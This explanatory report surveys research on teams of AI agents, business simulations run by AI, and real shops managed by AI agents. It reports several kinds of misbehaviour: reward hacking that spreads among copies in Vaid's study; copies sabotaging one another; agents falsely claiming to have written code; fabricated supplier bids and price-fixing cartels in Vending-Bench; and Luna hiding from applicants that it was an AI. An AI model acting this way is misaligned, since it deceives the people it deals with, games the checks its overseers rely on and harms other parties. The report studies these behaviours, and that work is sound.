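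Financial analysis benefited from a team because the work divides naturally. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at the company's official filings and a third at its operations. Making objects in Minecraft, by contrast, takes steps that depend on one another. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

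Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. If it holds generally, teams become less useful for a given job as models improve, though firms will presumably also give better models harder jobs.

Larger teams spent much more effort on talking. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) that a team of *n* agents needs as

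turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

An exponent of 2 would mean turns grew about as fast as the number of pairs of agents in the team. The formula implies about 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent took about seven. The ten-agent figure is extrapolated from much smaller teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit when agents built applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

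Checking one another's work reduced factual errors. Teams with a lead agent or discussion among peers made 22.7 per cent fewer than single agents, while groups of independent agents made 4.6 per cent more.

A more recent comparison, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), suggests that coordination can also help agents choose what to work on. Forty-five agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They specialised, built their own tools and searched where flaws were easiest to find. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each told where to look, found 21 using 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many per token. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to search. Within the core code, the two methods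 were about equally cost-effective.

### When the parts have to fit together

When agents search for flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder kind of teamwork with 652 programming tasks. Two agents each added a feature to the same program, working in separate copies. They could message each other but couldn't see each other's code. Software then merged the two versions and tested the result.

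Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. This reduced conflicting edits but did not make the finished program significantly more likely to work. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use. Two departments could similarly agree on who writes which page of a contract without agreeing on the price.

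To find out what had gone wrong, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts. In 42 per cent, an agent carried on as if its partner were not doing work the partner had clearly announced. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise, for instance by reporting that it had added code that was missing from the final version. In the other 26 per cent, the agents failed to communicate, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered.

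Some of these failures come from the set-up, since human programmers can usually look at a colleague's code. But earlier teams of agents with more structure had similar trouble. Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises. Teams often did little better than a single agent. About 42 per cent of failures came from poor design, such as unclear roles, and 37 per cent from agents that misunderstood one another or did not pass on information. The rest came from checking the work badly or stopping at the wrong time.

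### Facts that don't reach the group

A manager who consults four colleagues wants to hear what each of them alone knows. Anthropic tested whether AI agents share this kind of information by giving groups of four a decision, such as which candidate to hire, and dividing the relevant facts among them. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong candidate, while each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent.

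Groups of agents running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' difficulty was in sharing information. Human groups have the same weakness, since they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

Discussion can lead AI agents to abandon correct answers. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed attempts by teams of agents. Many of the errors appeared only after the agents first saw one another's answers, and in some cases an agent with the right answer gave way to a mistaken majority. The study covered only failures, so it does not measure how often discussion corrects a group's mistake. Still, a firm that asks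 its agents to reach a consensus could lose a correct warning from one of them.

### Building software with hundreds of agents

Despite these problems, much larger teams have completed substantial projects. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described using hundreds of agents to build a web browser. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week.

Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first tried a team of peers. Each agent claimed a task in a shared file and locked the file so that no other agent could take the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Replacing the locks helped, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks and avoided the hard ones.

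Cursor then divided the agents into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who each finished one task and ignored the rest. Another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This design solved most of the problems. Adding a manager for quality control didn't help, because it delayed more work than it improved, and the workers could already resolve conflicting edits themselves. The experiments used trillions of tokens, so computation clearly mattered, but the failure of the first design shows that more agents alone would not have been enough.

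The programmer Simon Willison had predicted that AI would not help build a browser like this until 2029. He found that the web pages the browser displayed were recognisable but had visible glitches, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*. In Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor says it never meant the browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code.

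In another project, 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The Hans India's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Agents Build a C Compiler From Scratch* reports that the work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler passed 99 per cent of a demanding set of tests and could build a working version of Linux, but it was less efficient than established compilers and relied on one of them for some steps. Nicholas Carlini, who led the project, stressed the importance of good tests. An agent can learn from a test, without exchanging messages, that its change has broken another agent's work.

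Cursor later used errors in a similar way. When an agent changes a shared design, everything that depends on the old one stops working. According to Cursor, the next agent to hit the error finds a note explaining the change and updates its own part. The Decoder adds that agents recorded their decisions in shared documents and that a neutral agent settled conflicting edits.

Newer models also need less help to avoid conflicts. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, only a small share of the agents' changes made it into the game, and the share fell as teams grew. Most changes by Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview made it in, but largely because the agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and still got most of their changes into the game. All the games were bad, and naming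 one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*.

### How cheating spreads among copies

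Agents that can read one another's work can learn from it, including how to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, much as if a test of an adding program expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

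When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could see their teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

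Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings worked much better if they came early. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82 per cent did if it was marked as accepted.

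Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

These results may not apply to every model or task. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in an earlier study that Vaid cites, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model behaves best may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass.

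In a firm of AI copies, one agent's bad habit could become common practice without anyone deciding that it should. If one agent closes complaints without solving them and the firm's software counts each as a success, other copies may find this method in the shared records and use it too. Patel's "mega-Sundar" could then pass the habit on to every new copy.

Starting again with new agents could limit the damage. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents with no such history. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In a complaints department, that could mean phoning a few customers to ask whether their problem was solved.

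Copies of an AI model with conflicting orders may sabotage one another. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began shutting down one another's programs and locking one another out. Most of these conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or of Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98 per cent of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

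### The few comparisons with people

The most direct comparison is *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), which tested AI models on a simple game that people had played earlier, in groups of 2 to 17. Each player picks a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players cannot talk or see one another's choices. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

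If ten players learn that their total is 20 short and each adds 20, the group overshoots by 180, so some players have to hold back. When players were told the size of the error, 19 per cent of those in the largest human groups kept the same number throughout the game, but none of the AI players did. On average, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of an error in the next round, while AI groups corrected 139 per cent and so overshot.

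People also improved from one game to the next, while the models mostly did not. But when players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, the best AI groups of two or three players needed fewer rounds than human groups, averaging 6.65 against 9.29. The models tested, which included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind the best ones now available.

Two other comparisons favour people. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that a human pilot scored 22.1 per cent on its hardest setting, while teams of AI agents averaged about 6 per cent. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) found that coordination and leadership were noticeably weaker in simulated teams than in the human teams they were meant to imitate.

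None of these studies gave teams of experienced professionals and teams of the newest agents the same budget and substantial project. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) comes closer to ordinary work. It describes how Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built a software product without writing any code by hand, in what the team estimates was a tenth of the usual time. But people directed the agents, so the estimate shows how much faster agents can carry out work, not whether they manage it better.

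### Cheaper hand-overs, costly mistakes

An AI team loses much less time than a human team when it replaces a worker. The compiler project went through about 2,000 sessions, and agents that had lost their earlier context could work out where the project stood from up-to-date documentation and tests. A person who took over a colleague's half-finished compiler might need weeks to understand it. A firm can also start hundreds of agents at once and run them overnight, without having to find a time when everyone can meet.

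However, it takes effort for an agent to pass on what it knows. Anthropic points out that people may spend a long time in meetings before they start work, while for an agent, explaining a task takes about as much effort as doing it. A lead agent may therefore save no effort by delegating with long instructions, but short ones risk duplicated work.

Training may reduce some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate instructions to make agents cooperate. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, organising themselves into teams without being told to. In September,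 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

These newer teams are good reason to think the failures in CooperBench may not be permanent. But in mathematics, agents can try many approaches at once and discard the ones that fail. Most firms also have work in which one department builds on another's mistakes. In that work, conflicting changes, unshared facts and copied errors can still outweigh the benefit of adding agents.

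## How well do AI systems run simulated companies?

The agents that built a compiler or searched for security flaws could usually find out quickly whether their work was good. A manager who raises prices may not learn for months whether it was a mistake, and by then competitors and the economy have changed too. Researchers study such decisions in simulations, where an agent can manage a year or more of business for a few hundred dollars. Unlike with a real shop, they can also restart the same economy with a different model in charge.

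### Five hundred days at a software start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. An agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

The agent can use 34 tools any number of times each simulated week. It sets prices and usage limits, buys advertising and server capacity, pays for research and customer support, negotiates with large corporate customers and posts on a simulated social network. It can also write programs to search the company's 19 database tables. At the start of each week, the software erases the agent's record of its actions, except for a file of notes that the agent keeps.

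The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price. Suppose a customer requires a quality of 40 from a $12 plan and 60 from a $25 plan. If he rates the product at 50, he will buy the $12 plan. The agent never sees these numbers, so it has to work out from sales, cancellations and complaints whether the $25 plan costs too much or the product isn't good enough.

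Spending also comes well before revenue. In the best run by Claude Fable 5, NovaMind's balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. Product improvements lose value over time because simulated competitors raise customers' expectations. Competitors catch up with the company's general improvements by a fifth to a half at a time. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy, and Fable 5 spent 88 per cent of its development money on those.

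Chen and colleagues gave 16 models three runs each. In the current version of the study, from July 2026, only three models finished their best run with more money than they started with: Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Four models went bankrupt in every run.

Ranking models by their best run overstates how well inconsistent models perform. Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs, even though all three used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events. If those two runs count as zero, its average was about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but even in its best run it lost nearly two-thirds of its starting money.

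### The fixed program that beat them

None of the 16 models matched the study's rule-based baseline, a fixed program that uses no AI model and finished with $15.8 million. The program charges $12, $25 and $55 a month for its three plans and never changes these prices. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for a single group of customers and $750 a day on advertising to them, and it adjusts server capacity to recent use. It does no market research and never negotiates.

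The models did better than this comparison suggests, because the program had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it with the same seed they used for the models, and reported the best one. A human manager who could replay the same 500 days 24 times would probably do well too. The program also started with information about which advertising channel worked best for its customers, while the agents had to find this out. Still, its result shows that a simple plan of spending heavily on one group of customers could earn more than anything the agents devised.

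Early press reports gave a different result. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* describes an earlier version of the study, in which Fable 5 made $47.2 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the program, whose score has not changed. In the July version, GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,000. The same model's place in such a ranking can evidently change a great deal between versions of a study.

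### Eight firms in one market

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight AI-run firms compete with one another, whereas NovaMind's competitors are part of the simulation and follow its rules. Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash and sells three grades of product to three types of customer over 500 days. Once a week, its agent can change prices, budgets and orders for new stock. A firm's result is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its value at the start.

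Yan and colleagues ran the market 27 times, which produced 216 company results. Companies lost money in 145 of these, though only 16 went bankrupt. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average profit of about $117,000, followed by Sol with $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max with $8,000. The other five AI models all did worse than a firm run by a fixed program, which lost $47,000 on average. Doubao Seed 1.8 lost $435,000 on average and went bankrupt in nine of its 24 runs.

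A firm in a shared market can profit at its rivals' expense. To measure this, Yan and colleagues ran the market with all eight models, then again with the fixed program replacing one of them. The economic conditions and the other seven models stayed the same, but those models could react differently. The table shows how much better or worse off the firms were with Sol or Astra in the market than with the fixed program in its place.

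| | With GPT-5.6 Sol | With GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own firm | +$132,000 | +$116,000 |
| Its seven rivals together | −$221,000 | +$350,000 |
| The whole market | −$90,000 | +$467,000 |

So Sol earned $132,000 more than the program would have earned in its place, but its rivals lost more than Sol gained.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose 600 shoppers find two firms and the option of buying nothing equally appealing, so 200 choose each. One firm then spends $700 on advertising that doubles its appeal. Because the simulation divides shoppers in proportion to appeal, 300 now buy from that firm, 150 buy from its rival and 150 buy nothing. If each sale brings in $10 before advertising costs, the first firm earns an extra $1,000 and is $300 better off after paying for the advertising. The rival loses $500, so the two firms together are $200 worse off.

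Sol spent more than Astra on marketing and capacity, and won more orders. Sol's rivals cut their spending, but on average they saved less than they lost in sales. Astra repeatedly trimmed its stock and unused capacity, and its rivals saved more than they lost in sales. Yan and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since the replacement test measures the effects but not their causes. Sol improved its own firm's result under all three sets of economic conditions tested, but reduced the market's total in only two. The market as a whole still lost money with Astra in it, though it lost less.

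### How the agents lose money

Some agents spend more than their business can support. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a start-up for a year, starting with $200,000 and earning money from contracts. Every completed contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it, so an agent that assigns everyone to every job soon has a much larger payroll. Agents also took on more work than their staff could finish, and each missed deadline cost them 35 per cent of the contract's advertised price. Seven of the 12 models finished with less than $200,000 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 did best, with $1.27 million and $1.21 million. The top models concentrated early on one or two clients, whose later contracts required less work.

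An agent can also overspend one decision at a time. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each manage a football club for 20 simulated years, buying players, negotiating contracts and answering to a board that could dismiss them. One model let a player raise his wage demand from 12 million a year to 18 million in three steps, because it could not judge what he was worth. Its club later became insolvent when the wage bill exceeded revenue.

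Other agents become too cautious. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8 tried many strategies early on, built up cash and then did much less. It had no customers left by the middle of its best run. The older Opus 4.7 kept cutting costs and waiting, and finished with about $71,000. In FM-Bench, too, models that left more cash idle tended to score lower.

Some of this caution comes from the software a model acts through. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 through Claude Code and Sol through Codex, both programming tools, the agents took fewer actions and earned less. Some of the caution may also be sensible in a game with a known end. Sol gradually lost all its customers by day 420 but still had the second-highest score, because only cash counts. A real owner would also care whether the company still had customers.

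Many agents also draw poor conclusions from their own records. In CEO-Bench, an agent choosing advertising channels at random would put 20 per cent of its spending into the best one for each group. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 exceeded that share, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell below it.

YC-Bench includes dishonest clients, who offer attractive fees and then add so much work that the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. About a third of the available contracts come from these clients. An agent can identify them only by noticing whose jobs keep failing. Half the models accepted their contracts more often than if they had chosen at random, and in two-thirds of the runs, the agent's notes contained no list of clients to avoid. YC-Bench attributes 47 per cent of bankruptcies to these clients.

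The football agents had similar trouble with prices. A selling club has a hidden asking price, which rises each time it rejects a bid. The models kept bidding too low, making a median of 30 offers for each player they signed. None of them worked out the real prices, even after hundreds of rejections.

Poor memory makes this kind of learning harder. In YC-Bench, an agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it will forget a dishonest client unless it writes the name down. How much an agent used its notes was the best predictor of its success. But notes can fail too, as in FM-Bench, where some agents added to theirs without ever removing anything and others rewrote the whole plan every season. A larger context window would let an agent keep more of its history, but the agent would still have to notice which clients caused the failures.

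### Invented bids and price-fixing

Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop, also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent operates a vending machine for a year. The current version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs. Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700, according to Chen and colleagues. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because Andon Labs also runs a version in which agents compete, and TechRepublic may be referring to that version when it describes the business as competitive.

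Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers while setting its record. Fable 5 had used similar tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told one supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and in Andon Labs' other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

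Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. It largely stopped negotiating deceptively and still joined price cartels, though less often. Results from one model are not enough to show that honesty caused the lower earnings. But the simulation may make lying more profitable than it would be in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI model plays the supplier in Vending-Bench and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In practice, a supplier could ask to see a rival quote that a buyer mentioned, and companies that fix prices could be taken to court.

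### How much the scores mean

These studies rarely show whether a person would have done better. CEO-Bench and CEO Arena have no human players. Chen and colleagues estimate that a nearly ideal strategy could earn $2.2 billion in CEO-Bench, but their calculation uses customer information that no manager in the game could see. For Vending-Bench, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, more than five times the record, but this figure doesn't come from a person playing the game.

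FM-Bench did include six people, all playing for the first time. Four failed to keep their clubs going for 20 years, and the best scored about as well as the weakest models. But six beginners are a small sample, and their results may be a poor guide to how an experienced manager would do. All 15 models lasted the full 20 years in each of their three runs. Fable 5 scored 90.9, close to the 95.5 of a program that could read the players' hidden abilities. Fixed programs without access to hidden information failed in seven of nine runs, so the success of the fixed program in CEO-Bench may not carry over to other businesses.

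The simulations also leave out much of a manager's job. In CEO-Bench, customers follow formulas and a single number represents product quality. An agent can pay to raise that number, but it cannot invent a new product. The simulation also omits legal compliance, security and raising money from investors, and NovaMind has no employees to supervise. YC-Bench has employees, but the agent can look up exactly how productive each one is and cannot hire or fire anyone. These scores therefore measure pricing and budgeting more than leading people.

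New models can quickly make the results out of date. The July version of CEO-Bench tested several models alongside their predecessors, under the same conditions:

| Older model | Best run | Bankruptcies | Newer model | Best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
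| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,000 | 1 of 3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bankrupt | 3 of 3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | Bankrupt | 3 of 3 | GLM 5.2 | $54,000 | 2 of 3 |

Every newer model's best run beat its predecessor's, two of them by a very wide margin. But in the three pairs from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newer model went bankrupt just as often as the older one. With only three runs per model, chance could hide a real improvement in reliability. The risk also depends on the business. Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs of NovaMind, but in none of its 24 runs in CEO Arena.

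## What happened when AI systems ran real shops and supervised real staff?

Unlike simulated customers, who follow formulas, real customers haggle, play tricks and walk past a shop without noticing it. Since early 2025, AI agents have run several small businesses with real money, most of them set up by Andon Labs. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company runs these businesses to find out what agents can and cannot do, and its founders say they don't want to build a chain of AI-run shops.

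### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first trial took place in spring 2025 at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop there for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

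Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It lost the most on metal cubes, which had caught on as an office joke and which it sold for less than it had paid.

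Staff also talked Claudius into discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they made up 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Claudius sometimes made things up. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this.

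By August 2025, seven such vending machines at AI and technology companies had served more than 500 customers and made over $14,000 in total sales. None had made a meaningful profit, even though people intervened regularly, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent announced a "happy hour" with everything at $1, accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, which it then let him pay out of that credit. By its own count, the agent had promised goods worth about $493,000 in return for $40. It cancelled the orders after someone questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for advice.

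### New tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic blamed many of the early mistakes on poor tools and on the model's training, which had made it too eager to please. For the second phase, it switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list showing what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Two AI colleagues joined Claudius. Clothius designed T-shirts and other merchandise, while Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

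The business expanded to New York and London and largely eliminated weeks with a loss, according to Anthropic's second-phase report, *Project Vend* (2025).

Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence".

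Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its AI chief executive. The chief executive and the agent it supervised ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. One would expect this weakness when a firm uses one copy of a model to check another.

Anthropic gives more of the credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it was instructed to look up both before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic also thinks it helped to give Clothius a clearly separate job, so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

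It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them at around the same time. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

Employees could still fool Claudius in other ways. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 law that bans such contracts. When somebody reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Wall Street Journal reporters later tested a machine in their newsroom, and it lost more than $1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

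### A shop with a lease and employees

Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI called Luna, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. The company also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent will total $270,000, so the budget cannot cover it without sales.

Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. It also applied for a loan, bzh.life reports. It advertised for staff on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone for 5 to 15 minutes and offered some of them work after one call, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It turned down computer science students who had no retail experience.

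Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It also left this out of the job advertisements because saying so would "likely deter good applicants". The workers earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

The stock seemed random to a reporter who visited in the first weeks. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes four copies of a book about mushrooms, a bowl of incense and many candles. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. Besides the unstaffed opening weekend, roster mistakes closed the shop for several days at one point, Spider's Web reports.

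Buying something could be difficult. There were no price tags, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna and trying payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken.

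### Whether the shop makes money

Early reports disagreed about the shop's finances. In late April, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) reported a claim that Luna was making a profit. A week later, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called it "reportedly profitable". But Bloomberg's figures from the same month, relayed by bzh.life, showed a loss of about $13,000.

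The two claims may refer to different things. If Luna buys a mug for $14 and sells it for $28, the shop makes $14 on the mug but still loses money unless its sales also cover rent and staff. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Two full-time workers at $23 an hour cost about $8,000 a month, and rent brings the total to about $15,500, or just over $500 a day. Rent and wages alone use up the $500, so Luna's figure makes sense only as what remains after paying for the goods. If goods cost half their sale price, the shop has to sell about $1,000 worth a day, or about 36 mugs.

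The early claims of profit were at best premature. In April Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The Next Web reported that the shop had not made a profit by mid-August, and SFGate reported losses in September.

### The first dismissal

Luna had hired three people by August, according to Pirate Wires. One of them had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no stronger action for months. It had written an attendance policy before the trouble started and then lost track of it.

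Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Andon Labs' account, retold in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), includes other signs that Luna had little authority. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then reversed the decision, but the worker bought them anyway. As a replacement, Luna recommended someone who had missed the first interview.

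Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Some much simpler software probably would have too, since the warehouse systems that count minutes between scans apply a fixed rule every time and could count late arrivals just as easily. Luna could discuss the problem with the worker, which those systems cannot do, but it did not reliably apply a rule it had written itself.

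The case does little to support the fear that AI managers will be quick to fire people, but Petersson worries that later ones might be, because developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly. It is also unclear how much of the decision was Luna's. Barmann suspects that the people behind the project led Luna to it, because they raised the question of whether to keep the worker.

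In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" when it gets stuck. That may be accurate for orders and prices, but the prompt for its hardest decision so far as a manager of people came from outside.

### A café with few customers

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with a budget of just over $21,000. Its manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. After a few weeks the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, PBS reported. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reported that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

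Swedish businesses rely heavily on BankID, a digital identity that Mona could not use. Mona therefore chose suppliers that did not require it, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, as tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* recounts. People had to handle tasks that required BankID, such as tax registration. To get a permit for outdoor tables, Mona sent the police a sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police returned the application for changes.

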